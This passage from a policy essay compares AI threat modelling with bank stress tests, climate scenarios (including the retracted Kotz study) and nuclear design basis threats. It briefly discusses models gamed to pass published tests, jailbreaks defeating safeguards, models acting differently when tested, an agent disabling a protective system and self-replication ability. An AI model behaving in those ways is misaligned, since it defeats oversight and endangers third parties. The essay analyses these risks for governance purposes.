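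The way losses are calculated is much harder to copy. OFHEO had almost two decades of mortgage records, and its model was still badly wrong. An AI developer has no balance sheet listing the hospitals its users might attack, and few records of earlier attacks to estimate the damage from. SaferAI had to rely heavily on expert judgement instead.

Developers also have no equivalent of capital. A bank that does badly in a test can hold more capital in proportion to its projected losses and go on lending. For AI, the closest substitute is stronger safeguards. A regulator could limit the losses that a model adds, and a developer over the limit would have to make it harder for gangs to use the model's dangerous abilities. But safeguards are harder to measure than capital, because a developer can only estimate how often they will fail, and a single new jailbreak could suddenly make that estimate wrong.

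A test also needs a remedy for those who fail it. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, written for a Microsoft series on lessons for AI, Judge explains why the first American bank stress test after the crisis, in 2009, was credible. Regulators could be strict because Congress had already provided $700 billion that the government could use to rescue any bank that failed. Regulators without a remedy have a reason to avoid finding failures. For AI, regulators would need to decide in advance what happens if every leading model fails, such as restricting some abilities to approved users.

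Without such plans, even a well-chosen scenario may achieve little. *Stress Testing Governance* (Van Loo, 2022) describes how American agencies rehearsed for a pandemic spreading from China the year before COVID-19, and for a New Orleans hurricane months before Katrina. Such exercises too often did not significantly improve readiness for the disasters that followed.

A test before release covers an AI model only as it is that day, much as OFHEO's test left out future loans. People may later connect the model to new tools or find better ways to instruct it, so developers would have to repeat the test after release. They would also have to replace its tasks much faster than OFHEO or the Fed have changed their stress-test models, since AI models mastered Cybench within months of SaferAI's study. Yearly public comment could work for choosing the harms and limits, but it would be too slow for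 the tasks.

Publishing a scenario is also riskier for AI than for banking, because attackers, unlike a recession, can adapt to it. A developer could also train its model to refuse requests that resemble the published attack. The model would then pass the test but might still help attackers who use a different method.

Some people already propose AI stress tests for a different purpose. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary inquiry that they could be "extremely valuable", according to QA Financial's *Standard Chartered legal head flags urgent push for AI stress testing*. Hall is concerned that many firms in financial markets may use similar AI models that all react to a crisis in the same way. Such a test would examine the firms that use AI, not whether a developer's model could help criminals.

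Reverse stress tests may be the easiest kind for AI developers to adopt, because they require no loss history. A developer could start with a hypothetical outcome, such as three hospitals losing their records for two weeks, and look for every way its model might have contributed. Its staff might think of a stolen password, the company that services the scanners or a hospital's own maintenance agent. A regulator that collected the results from a dozen companies could see which routes only one of them had found, although the results would not show which developer's model is safest.

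## Climate scenarios and an error that central banks shared

The Fed's stress test covers nine quarters, but a bank with thirty-year loans on coastal houses also has reason to worry about the climate in 2050. Few central banks could model both the climate and the world economy that far ahead on their own. In December 2017, eight central banks and supervisors founded the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS) to share this work. Membership is voluntary and stood at 152 in January 2026 (NGFS, *From Principles to Practice*, 2026).

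The network's climate scenarios give supervisors a consistent basis for judging risk. If the central banks of Japan and Canada both assume 3 °C of warming and the same carbon prices, differences between their results mostly reflect the two countries' banks and economies. *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios*, by the accounting and consulting firm Forvis Mazars, reports that the European Central Bank, the Bank of England and the authorities of Canada, Singapore, Hong Kong and Japan used earlier versions of the scenarios in stress tests.

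### From emissions to lost output

Each scenario starts from an assumption about policy. Under "Current Policies", as the NGFS (2025) describes it, governments add nothing to their existing measures, and the world warms by about 3 °C by 2100. Under "Net Zero 2050", they adopt strict policies immediately, and warming in 2100 is 1.5 °C. "Fragmented World" falls in between, at 2.4 °C. In it, countries with net-zero targets get only about 80% of the way to them, and other countries keep their existing policies.

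Researchers use three models of energy, land and the economy to turn each assumption into a path of emissions and carbon prices. Climate models turn the emissions into temperatures and rainfall, and a damage function turns these into lost output. NiGEM, a model of the world economy, then calculates how the losses and carbon prices affect each country.

The damage function has the same role as the expert estimates that link test scores to successful attacks in SaferAI's risk models. Its results depend heavily on how long a rise in temperature keeps reducing growth. Suppose a rise takes 0.5% off a region's output in the first year. If growth then returns to normal, the region ends up 0.5% poorer than it would have been. If the same rise takes off another 0.5% in each of the next nine years, the region ends up about 5% poorer.

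### The paper behind the 2024 figures

The fourth version of the NGFS scenarios used a damage function based only on average temperature. Projected losses of global output in 2050 ranged from 2% under Net Zero 2050 to 5% under Current Policies. On 5 November 2024 the NGFS released the fifth version, Phase V, with a new damage function, and projected losses rose to between 7% and 15% (NGFS, 2024). These losses are relative to a world without climate change, and the economy still grows in every scenario.

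The new function came from "The economic commitment of climate change", which Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz published in *Nature* on 17 April 2024. All three worked at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) in Germany. They used economic data for regions within countries, included rainfall and daily weather as well as average temperature, and traced losses for up to ten years after a change in climate. The NGFS attributes most of the increase in its figures to these lasting losses.

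Kotz and colleagues projected that climate change would lower incomes by 19% by mid-century, at a cost of $38 trillion a year. Retraction Watch (2025), a news site that covers retractions, reports that the researchers also projected a 62% loss of global output by 2100, about three times the loss projected in similar earlier studies.

*Nature* had received two critiques of the paper before the NGFS released Phase V, but had published neither. Pielke, a political scientist who often criticises climate research, dates them to 8 May and 16 September 2024 in *Too Big to Fail*. *Nature* put a public warning on the paper on 6 November. Pielke dates the Phase V release to 8 November, which would mean that the NGFS went ahead despite the warning. The NGFS's own date for the release is the day before the warning. Either way, the NGFS took nine months to pass a warning on to its users.

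### Uzbekistan and the regions that moved together

Thomas Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang wrote the second critique, which *Nature* published on 6 August 2025, after finding an error in the data for Uzbekistan. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) explains that the figures for 1995–1999 came from an incorrect currency conversion and those from 2000 onwards from another source. The data therefore showed output falling by about 90% in 2000 and rebounding as sharply a decade later, according to Environmental Health News' *Data glitch in Uzbek GDP skews major climate damage forecast*. The Daily Herald cites World Bank figures in which the country's yearly growth over the past 40 years ranged from −0.2% to 7.7%.

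In a statistical model of how weather affects growth, such swings can look like effects of the weather. When Bearpark and colleagues removed Uzbekistan from the data, the projected loss for 2050 fell from 19% to 6%, and the loss for 2100 fell from 62% to 23%.

The other critique, published a week later, concerned uncertainty. Schötz (2025), in *Matters Arising*, pointed out that Kotz and colleagues had treated regions of the same country as largely independent evidence. There were about 20 regions per country, and the part of their growth that the model left unexplained had an average correlation of 0.65. For a simple average, 20 regions with that correlation contain about as much information as 1.5 independent ones:

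20 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.65) = 1.5

In the original paper, the damage under high and low emissions became statistically distinguishable in 2049. With Schötz's correction, this did not happen before 2100. This means that these data and methods can't reliably measure the harm from climate change, not that climate change is harmless.

Kotz and colleagues accepted most of the criticism and released a revision on the day Bearpark and colleagues' critique appeared. They corrected the Uzbek data, removed growth figures that spanned two data sources, added a control for long-term trends and allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 km apart. PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) gives the new cost as $32 trillion a year.

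| Estimate | Loss around 2050 |
|---|---|
| NGFS, fourth version, Current Policies | 5% |
| NGFS, Phase V, Current Policies | 15% |
| Original paper | 19% (likely range 11–29%) |
| Original paper without Uzbekistan | 6% |
| The authors' revision | 17% (likely range 6–31%) |

The NGFS measures global output and the paper averages regional losses by population, so their figures aren't directly comparable. As a rough guide, if the network's 15% loss shrank in proportion to the paper's estimate, it would become 14% with the paper's revision but only 5% without Uzbekistan, which would cancel the whole increase since the fourth version.

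It is still unclear which correction is better. Hsiang objected that the revision changed the model in a way that preserved the original answer. PIK replied that each change responded to a point the critics had raised, and that the revised model depends less on data from Uzbekistan.

Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision still ignored strong correlations between distant regions of the same economic zone. PIK (2025) responded that correlations fade with distance and that the authors had also tested other cut-offs. Schötz seems to have the better argument, because in the original model, regions of the same country were as closely correlated when more than 1,000 km apart (0.66) as when closer (0.65). Correlations may appear to fade with distance only because distant regions usually belong to different countries.

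*Nature* judged the changes too substantial for a correction, and the authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. In PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), they and the institute took full responsibility and said they would submit a new version for peer review.

### Who relied on the figures, and how the NGFS responded

Pielke lists the US Congressional Budget Office, the OECD, the World Bank and Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility among the organisations that had used the paper. The NGFS had the widest reach, because it offered the figures to about 150 authorities at once.

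How much harm the error did is less certain. The six authorities that Forvis Mazars names had used earlier versions of the scenarios, so their stress tests did not contain it. There is little public evidence that any supervisor made a bank hold more capital because of Phase V. The case clearly shows that one shared input can expose many users to the same error, but it is weak evidence of how many acted on it.

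The network's first response was mild. In August 2025 the NGFS told users that the authors had revised their analysis "with limited impacts on results" and that the revision still needed peer review. The judgment that the impacts were limited was the authors' own, and the notice did not mention that removing one country cut the loss by two thirds.

The network's later notices were more useful. In November it listed the figures that depended on the paper, including the losses from gradual climate change and any results that combined these losses with the costs of climate policy. Emissions paths, most results on policy costs and a separate set of short-term scenarios were unaffected.

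The NGFS told users to take the retraction into account but left the Phase V figures in place. It announced an independent scientific advisory committee and promised a new method in the next version, due at the end of 2026. As of 23 October 2026, the latest entries on the NGFS publications page did not include that version.

### The complaint that the losses are too low

Other critics think the scenarios understate the cost of climate change. The NGFS does not model tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly, as when an ice sheet collapses. It also leaves out migration and damage to nature. The network says it excludes tipping points because their effects are very uncertain and often take centuries, longer than its scenarios last.

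These critics include the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, a British professional body. Actuaries help insurers prepare for rare but ruinous losses, so a scenario that omits the worst outcomes is of little use to them, even if its central estimate is good. A calculation that leaves out tipping points in effect assumes that they will cost nothing.

A better damage function of the same kind would not solve this. *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021) criticises studies that predict the effects of global warming by comparing today's warm and cool regions. American farming, for example, depends on today's weather, but also on soils that formed in past climates and a political system that distributes the harvest. Kotz and colleagues avoided this mistake by following the same regions over time, but their records of past weather and growth could not contain the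 economic effects of a collapsing ice sheet either.

The evidence that the scenarios omit important dangers is very strong, because the NGFS says so itself, but there is much weaker evidence on how much the omissions matter. Altiorem's *Recalibrating climate risk* summarises a report that suggests showing losses of 44–88% at 3 °C of warming, a wide range that mostly reflects uncertainty about the losses.

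If an overestimate and an omission happened to offset each other, a bank's total could be roughly right. The bank could still be wrong about which of its loans are in danger, because the Uzbek error concerned ordinary changes in weather and growth, while a collapsing ice sheet would mainly threaten coasts.

### Whether prominence exposed the error

The dates only partly support the idea that more people have a reason to check a number when many rely on it. Schötz sent a critique to *Nature* three weeks after the paper appeared, and Bearpark and colleagues sent theirs seven weeks before the NGFS released Phase V, so the release cannot have prompted either one. The paper's fame is a more plausible cause, since it was the second most mentioned climate paper in the media in 2024, and its results were surprisingly large.

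In December 2024 Gregory Hopper of the Bank Policy Institute, the lobby group for large banks, also criticised the network's new damage function. Hopper found that in the paper's model a change in temperature did as much damage seven years later as in the first year, and that the statistical evidence for this was weak. Banks had a financial interest in lower damage figures, but that also gave them a reason to look closely. Hopper nevertheless seems to have missed the Uzbek error.

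Open data and code probably did more to expose the error than the network's use of the paper. Schötz worked with the paper's published files, and Hopper later estimated that anyone could have confirmed the Uzbek problem in about a day by removing Uzbekistan and rerunning the model. Outsiders could not check a secret library of threat models this way, however many developers used it.

One case also can't show that prominent errors usually come to light, because nobody can count the errors that stay hidden. *NGFS scenarios and the damage done*, by the financial think tank Carbon Tracker, questions another shared result, that oil prices rise in every NGFS scenario, even those where demand falls quickly. Even in the Uzbek case, almost 19 months passed between the first critique and the retraction, and Phase V was available to supervisors for the last 13.

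### What would have limited the damage

The easiest remedy would have been a test before adoption, in which the NGFS removed each country in turn and checked whether the results changed much. This would have exposed the dependence on Uzbekistan even if no one suspected the Uzbek data.

Publishing results for several damage functions would have helped too. The network plotted the old function beside the new one in its 2024 overview. If it had also released full sets of results for both, supervisors could have seen how much their findings depended on the choice of function, and could have kept using the old one after the retraction.

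However, two functions that share data or authors are a weak check on each other, and Wenz also co-wrote the study behind the old one. EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* offers a more independent comparison. The institute used different data, without the Uzbek problem, and its estimates were of the same order of magnitude as those of Kotz and colleagues. This supports the view that climate change will do substantial economic damage, but the match is too loose to decide between 6% and 19%.

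The NGFS could list the affected results so precisely because it already numbered its versions and labelled those results, but it had no quick replacement for them. PIK's *NGFS VI*, which describes the institute's work on the next version, mentions a two-year update cycle. An interim release with the old damage function would have given supervisors usable figures in the meantime.

An earlier warning would have given users up to nine more months to reconsider. The network had said from the start that its estimates were very uncertain, but supervisors could not have known from this that one country's data might account for most of the loss. A warning about that data would have been more useful, though a supervisor in the middle of a stress test would still have needed another estimate to use. AI developers would need a replacement even sooner, because they may have to decide on a release within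 days of learning that a shared estimate is wrong.

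## Nuclear design basis threats and their AI counterpart

A design basis threat is the adversary that a government requires a nuclear facility to be able to defend against. It specifies how many people might attack, what weapons and skills they have, and whether an employee helps them. Nuclear regulators therefore describe an attacker, whereas bank regulators describe a recession and central banks describe a warmer world. A design basis threat doesn't specify the events, so each site works out how such people would attack its own fences and buildings. This makes it more specific than a common template but less specific than a reference scenario.

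### From intelligence to a mock attack

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)'s voluntary guidance, *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, explains the method. A government first assigns responsibilities to its agencies. Intelligence services, police and the nuclear regulator then collect information about possible attackers, discard what isn't credible, and write a national threat assessment.

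From this assessment, officials select the attackers who could cause an unacceptable release of radiation or steal dangerous material. They sort these attackers into types and list each type's attributes. The IAEA's model form has rows for the number of attackers and their funding, weapons, explosives, tools, planning skills, insider help and willingness to die. The attributes must be believable together, so officials shouldn't just add the best hackers to the largest group.

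The IAEA also tells officials to ignore a site's existing defences when they decide whether an attacker is capable enough to include in the design basis threat. Otherwise they might leave out an attacker that an existing wall would stop, and the operator might later remove the wall because no listed attacker made it necessary.

Officials then make a policy decision about how strong the assumed attacker should be. They can make it stronger to allow for gaps in intelligence, or weaker because protection would cost society more than it is worth. The final document therefore combines findings about attackers with a judgement about how much to demand of operators.

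In the United States, the public part of the design basis threat is a short federal rule, section 73.1 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Purpose and scope*. As of July 2026, it described attackers with military training who are "willing to kill or be killed" and know which equipment to destroy. They may attack in one group or several, with automatic weapons, explosives, vehicles and an insider who supplies information or joins in the violence. The rule also lists truck bombs, boat bombs and, without further detail, "a cyber attack".

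The public text leaves out the number of attackers and the size of the bombs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear plants, gives these details to operators but not to the public. Each operator then writes a security plan for the NRC to approve.

The NRC tests the plans with mock attacks, described in detail in *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. A trained team with laser guns tries to reach equipment whose destruction would release radiation. The team usually attacks three times over three days, and each site is inspected this way every three years.

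Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001*, reports that 27 of the 57 plants that had undergone these tests by 1998 failed to stop the attackers, even though their owners had strengthened security beforehand. Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for stricter nuclear security. The industry pressed the NRC to end the tests, and the NRC suspended them in the summer of 1998.

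### Where the operator's duty ends

The design basis threat also divides responsibility between the operator and the state. The operator must be able to deal with attackers up to the specified level, and the state is mainly responsible for stronger ones. The IAEA recommends this division because an operator may lack the means to resist a stronger attacker, such as a small army. Operators may still have to help the state respond or limit the damage.

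American rules have contained such a limit since 1967, when the NRC's predecessor exempted plants from defending against an "enemy of the United States". According to GAO, the worry was that Cuba might attack a plant in Florida. The NRC also considers airborne attacks beyond the ability of a private security force to stop. Plants must still take readily available measures to limit the consequences of an air attack, and the NRC works with the aviation authorities to prevent one.

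This arrangement makes somebody responsible for every threat, at least on paper. But it gives operators a reason to argue that a threat is the state's responsibility if it is expensive to defend against, and the state may then do little about it. Drones are a likely example. The IAEA advises governments to consider drone attacks, but according to Lyman, the NRC has never required plants to defend against them.

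### The weapons that the NRC removed

The NRC issued its first design basis threat in the late 1970s. It added a vehicle bomb to it after the World Trade Center was bombed and a car crashed through the gate of a nuclear plant, both in 1993. It adopted a larger revision in April 2003 in response to the attacks of September 2001.

NRC staff first looked at what terrorists had done elsewhere. For each weapon or tactic, the staff asked who had used it, how often, against what kind of target, and whether the country was at peace. They based the number of attackers on the size of known terrorist cells. They rejected a larger number because the authorities would be more likely to discover a larger group before it attacked.

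In January 2003 the staff sent a draft to the industry and other interested parties, and continued to analyse intelligence while receiving comments. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, objected to three main elements of the draft. GAO, which had access to the confidential versions, traced what happened to each element.

| Element | Industry's objection | Result |
|---|---|---|
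| Vehicle bomb | Unlikely to be so large, and some sites lack room for barriers | Staff reduced it to the size the industry proposed |
| Weapons | One would cost $1–7 million per site to defend against, plus up to $2 million a year | Staff dropped several, and the commissioners dropped two more |
| Violent insider | $2–8 million per site for equipment, plus $5 million a year for staff | Staff kept it, and the commissioners let plants reduce the likelihood by screening employees |

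The commissioners' decision gave no reason for removing the two weapons, although there was strong evidence for including them. Police had found one in weapons caches in the United States, and the other appeared in captured terrorist training videos. One commissioner thought both were typical of an enemy of the United States. Another agreed that their use had become more likely but wanted to know whether a private force could reasonably defend against them.

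GAO concluded that the process created the "appearance" of industry influence on the threat assessment. Danielle Brian of the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, went further in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, calling the influence real and inappropriate.

The evidence that the industry influenced the NRC staff is fairly strong. GAO found that the staff made changes the industry wanted even though the intelligence had not changed. The Department of Energy, which has its own design basis threat, used similar intelligence for comparable facilities and kept several weapons that the NRC left out. But the industry may have been right about the bomb in the draft, since terrorists had rarely used one that large. The staff also overruled the industry on insiders.

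The NRC replied that the changes came from further analysis and from considering what defences were reasonable. To save time after September 2001, it had consulted the industry during the assessment instead of afterwards, and it said it had since returned to consulting afterwards. It neither agreed nor disagreed with GAO's recommendation to set explicit criteria for what a private force should have to resist, but argued that detailed criteria were unnecessary and could unduly restrict the commissioners' judgement.

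This defence is only partly convincing. The commissioners may decide that a threat is too expensive to guard against. But if they remove a weapon from the list for that reason, they should say so, because attackers are no less likely to use it. The honest approach would have been to keep the weapon in the assessment and make the state responsible for defending against it.

The NRC later assigned other branches to receive industry comments, and GAO marked all its recommendations as implemented. For the missing criteria, GAO cited a March 2007 rule explaining that the exemption for enemies of the United States covers attacks that usually only a foreign military could carry out. The rule clarified that limit but did not define the other, which is how much expense is too much for a private force.

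### The rule in 2026

The 2007 rule, which Congress ordered in 2005, made cyberattacks and boat bombs explicit in the public text. The Congressional Research Service (2006) lists other additions in the draft rule, such as attackers who arrive in several teams and a vehicle bomb timed to coincide with an assault.

The NRC is changing the security requirements related to the design basis threat. A May 2025 executive order directed it to reduce "unnecessary burdens" and respond to "credible risks". In February 2026 the NRC dropped three unfinished security rules, one dating from 2007, according to Nuclear News' *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel* (2026).

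The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made a much larger proposal in June, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026). Plants would still have to protect against the design basis threat, but the NRC would drop the minimum of ten armed responders. With the NRC's permission, a plant could rely entirely on the police or other outside forces. Tactical drills would fall from four a year to two, and each guard would take part in a full mock attack every three years instead of every year. The NRC estimates that the industry would save between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on how one values future savings. Public comments closed on 27 July.

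Ho Nieh, chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), argues in *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* (2026) that the existing rules reflect past threats and technologies. The argument has some merit, because a modern sensor may detect an intruder better than a guard under the prescribed lighting, and a rule that specifies results lets plants use such sensors.

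Critics think the proposal goes much too far. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), Lyman says guards would no longer have to prevent some attacks that release more radiation than the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The group does welcome stricter protection for certain fuels that terrorists could use to make a bomb.

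The NRC's argument for specifying results instead of methods is hard to reconcile with fewer drills, because the NRC needs good tests of whether plants achieve those results. The critics also report that the NRC has eliminated its Office of Nuclear Security and Incident Response, which contained both the threat analysts and the branches that took over contact with the industry after GAO's review. It is unclear whether the NRC has kept threat analysis and industry contact separate.

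### A wrong adversary and a failed defence

A nuclear site can be unsafe because the government told it to prepare for the wrong attacker, or because its defenses fail against an attacker it was meant to stop. On 28 July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences of the Y-12 complex in Tennessee and reached the building where the United States stores weapons-grade uranium. They painted slogans and hammered on its wall.

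Y-12 belongs to the Department of Energy, whose design basis threat for sites with such material was stricter than the NRC's for power plants. The three unarmed activists who broke in were far weaker than the attackers the site had to be able to stop. The department's inspector general found that a camera had been broken for about six months, that guards were used to false alarms, and that some who heard the hammering took it for maintenance work. A better description of the attacker would not have fixed these problems.

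Mock attacks are good at finding such failures. At one power plant GAO visited, attackers got into the protected area in all three exercises and reached their targets in two, although it was unclear whether guards had "shot" them first. The owner spent $37 million on improvements in six months, and the plant passed a second inspection.

But the exercises reveal little about whether the design basis threat specifies the right attacker, because the mock attackers may use only the weapons, numbers and tactics it includes. If the NRC removes a weapon from the document, the exercises no longer test plants against that weapon. As a partial remedy, the NRC approved an optional, harder mock attack for plants that clearly win the first two.

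AI developers need the same distinction. Suppose a gang uses a published jailbreak to get a model's help with a hospital attack that the developer had foreseen. The developer's safeguards failed, and it should repair them. If the model instead helps the gang get in through the company that services the hospital's scanners, and nobody tested for that, the developer has to change its threat model, because repeating the old test would not cover that route.

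### RAND's five attackers

The nearest AI counterpart to a design basis threat concerns the theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A thief who has the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by the research organisation RAND, ranks potential attackers in five categories and sets a security level for each. A developer reaches a level when it can probably stop the attackers in that category.

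| Level | Attackers | Approximate resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking organisations, in routine operations | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
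| 5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND publishes the kind of numbers that the NRC keeps secret, which makes its scale easy to use, and companies and regulators have begun to use it. Google's 2025 framework recommended security generally in line with level 2 for models that cross its thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks, and level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. The EU's Code of Practice describes the outside thieves that companies must guard against in almost the same terms as RAND's third category, with amounts in euros instead of dollars. The SL5 Task Force, a group of security specialists, has started to turn the fifth level into detailed requirements.

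RAND's scale has made commitments only somewhat easier to compare. Anthropic's May 2025 security standard used the company's own levels. It covered criminal groups but excluded sophisticated insiders and state hackers who target the company specifically. RAND's third category includes insiders, so Anthropic's standard falls between two of RAND's levels. Google's phrase "generally in line" is also open to interpretation.

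A more serious weakness is that the levels describe what a company aims for. No government sends a team of ten with $1 million every three years to try to steal a model, then makes the company fix the weaknesses the team finds. Two companies can therefore both promise level 3 even if one of them would lose its weights to a much weaker group. A regulator could add such tests without changing RAND's categories.

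RAND's units will also need revision as AI improves. If AI agents let each hacker do the work of five, a gang of ten has the capacity of fifty. A company that could stop ten people in 2024 may then fail against ten in 2026, even though the category's written definition is the same. Its maintainers could prevent this unnoticed change by stating which AI tools the attackers have, just as developers should state the risk baseline in other threat models.

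### How far the comparison holds

The comparison with a nuclear site works well for the theft of model weights. The developer controls the data centre, the attackers want to get in, and the state can defend against threats beyond the company's means. A government might make companies responsible for defending against RAND's first three categories of attacker and help them against the other two with intelligence and staff vetting. In return, the companies would have to let the government test their defences.

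Misuse is harder to fit into a design basis threat, because the attacker is the developer's customer and the target belongs to a third party. A government could still specify the adversary. For example, it might require a developer to show that five people with ordinary attack tools, $50,000, two months, twenty false accounts and every published jailbreak cannot use its model to take control of a defended hospital network. Each developer would then design tests to suit its own safeguards. The proposal for federal hazard levels would give American agencies a related power, although it grades models instead of attackers.

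However, a nuclear operator controls both the target and the guards, whereas in the hospital case the developer controls the model and the hospital controls the network. If the specified gang succeeds, each can blame the other, so the government would have to divide the duty between them as well as between companies and the state. This division does not work for a model with open weights, because the developer cannot close accounts or monitor traffic once people have downloaded the model.

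A model that causes harm by itself most resembles the insider in the American rule, who can open doors and disable alarms. The hospital's maintenance agent, for example, has legitimate access and switches off a protective system. Nuclear plants reduce this danger with background checks, drug tests and psychological evaluations. Developers test their models' behaviour instead, but a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Developers also change the adversary whenever they train a new model, whereas nuclear operators do not make terrorists stronger.

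The IAEA advises officials to be cautious about excluding a highly capable attacker only because it seems to have no motive. The UK AI Security Institute found that models were increasingly able to copy themselves to other computers, but it had no evidence that they tried to do so spontaneously. By the IAEA's reasoning, a developer should keep such a model on its list of adversaries, at least until it has much better evidence about the model's aims.

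The nuclear process is also far too slow for AI. The NRC reviewed the threat every six months but had revised the design basis threat only twice by 2006. After September 2001, the NRC took 19 months to issue the new version, and plants had another 18 months to comply. At the pace the UK AI Security Institute measured, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow about 25-fold in those 37 months.

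Besides a full review every 12 to 18 months, the IAEA suggests that governments agree in advance on several alert levels, each requiring operators to introduce extra measures at once. For AI, a regulator could agree with developers that if any model completes a certain hospital attack in testing, all the developers will restrict the relevant abilities to approved users within days. The regulator could revise the description of the gang afterwards.

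## Whether common threat models make every developer miss the same dangers

Every American nuclear plant prepares for the attacker that the NRC describes. When the commissioners removed two weapons from the 2003 draft of that description, they excused every plant from defending against those weapons. AI developers that adopt common threat models could similarly all miss a danger that the models omit. But most of them would also get better threat models than they write now.

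### What sharing improves and what it spreads

Sharing threat models would help the weakest developers most. The twelve published frameworks scored between 8% and 34% in the review by Stelling and colleagues, and three of them describe no attacker for weapons or cyberattacks. A gang that gets no help from a careful company's model can try a careless company's, so improving the worst threat model may prevent more harm than perfecting the best one. Small developers can already copy METR's example framework, and a library of worked scenarios would give them much more to copy.

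A library would also make better use of scarce experts, since a dozen companies would struggle to each assemble a good panel. Unusual results would also be easier to spot if every developer ran the same scenario. If four models help the simulated gang through three steps of the hospital attack, and a fifth, equally capable model helps with none, the fifth company may have tested its model badly.

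The MIT repository offers some evidence that pooling finds more dangers. The average document in it covers only a third of the kinds of risk that all the documents cover together. This result is partly due to the method, because the researchers shaped their list of kinds to fit the same documents.

But developers who rely on a shared list can miss dangers it leaves out, even when everything they record fits one of its categories. The ATT&CK catalogue had no entry for an AI agent that runs an attack from stage to stage and decides for itself what to try next. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) still matched all 13,873 recorded actions of Anthropic's banned accounts to an ATT&CK category. The most dangerous attacker, an espionage group, scored 100 out of 100 on Anthropic's own risk scale but used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. Anthropic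 could see the gap because it had this risk score as well as the catalogue, while a company with only the catalogue would have had no reason to look further.

Companies can also tailor their preparations to a published list of threats. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed their published stress test and still needed a rescue. An AI developer could likewise pass a test based on a published hospital scenario without being much safer.

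Sharing spread errors mainly where it replaced users' own work. About 150 authorities had access to one climate damage estimate, since retracted, and few could have produced their own. Sharing is safer when it adds other people's findings to what a user already has, as when a company checks its own list of dangers against the repository. Copying even a flawed library may help a developer that has no threat model, but it could hurt a careful developer that then stopped searching for dangers itself.

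### Five developers and one danger

Suppose that five developers each overlook a certain danger with probability 0.2. It might be that gangs can enter hospitals through the company that services their scanners. If the developers err independently, it is very unlikely that all five overlook it:

0.2⁵ = 0.00032

But it is quite likely that at least one does:

1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67

Suppose instead that all five rely on one library, written by better experts, that omits the danger with probability 0.05. Then either all five overlook it or none do, so both probabilities are 0.05.

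The library raises the chance that all five developers miss the danger about 156-fold, which is the worry about correlated blind spots. But a gang needs only one helpful model. If it can open accounts with all five companies and use the least protected model, the relevant risk is that at least one developer missed the danger, and the library cuts that chance from 0.67 to 0.05.

The situation is different when the victim chooses the model, as when a hospital picks the agent that maintains its network. If developers overlook some failure of such agents independently, an average of one in five developers is unprepared, but hospitals can switch to another developer's agent once the failure appears. With the library, the average falls to one in twenty, but if the library is wrong, every hospital is exposed at once and has no safer agent to switch to.

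In principle, developers can do better than under either arrangement by working independently and then telling one another what they found. If any one of the five notices the danger, all of them are protected, and the chance that any developer remains unprepared is 0.00032.

The example assumes that developers are equally good, that they guard against every danger they recognise, and that users of the library add nothing to it. It also assumes that findings reach rivals in time and that rivals believe them. In practice, five teams would also send one another many false alarms, and somebody would have to sort through them.

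The most important assumption is independence. Suppose instead that one danger in eight is hard to think of, so that each developer overlooks it with probability 0.9, while developers overlook the other dangers with probability 0.1. Each developer still overlooks 20% of dangers on average (⅛ × 0.9 + ⅞ × 0.1 = 0.2). But all five now overlook the same danger far more often:

⅛ × 0.9⁵ + ⅞ × 0.1⁵ = 0.074

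| Arrangement | Independent errors: at least one misses | Independent errors: all miss | Some hard dangers: at least one misses | Some hard dangers: all miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate work, kept private | 0.67 | 0.00032 | 0.48 | 0.074 |
| One shared library | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Separate work, then shared findings | 0.00032 | 0.00032 | 0.074 | 0.074 |

With these figures, the library does slightly better than five developers who pool their findings. The case for separate threat models therefore depends on whether separate teams make different mistakes.

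### Separately written programs that failed together

Software engineers faced the same question in the 1980s. Some hoped to make critical software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions and accepting the majority's answer. This method, called N-version programming, works best if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do, with 27 students at two universities.

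Knight and Leveson had students each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They told the students not to discuss the project, then ran all the programs on the same million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed, about ten times as often as independent failures would predict. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

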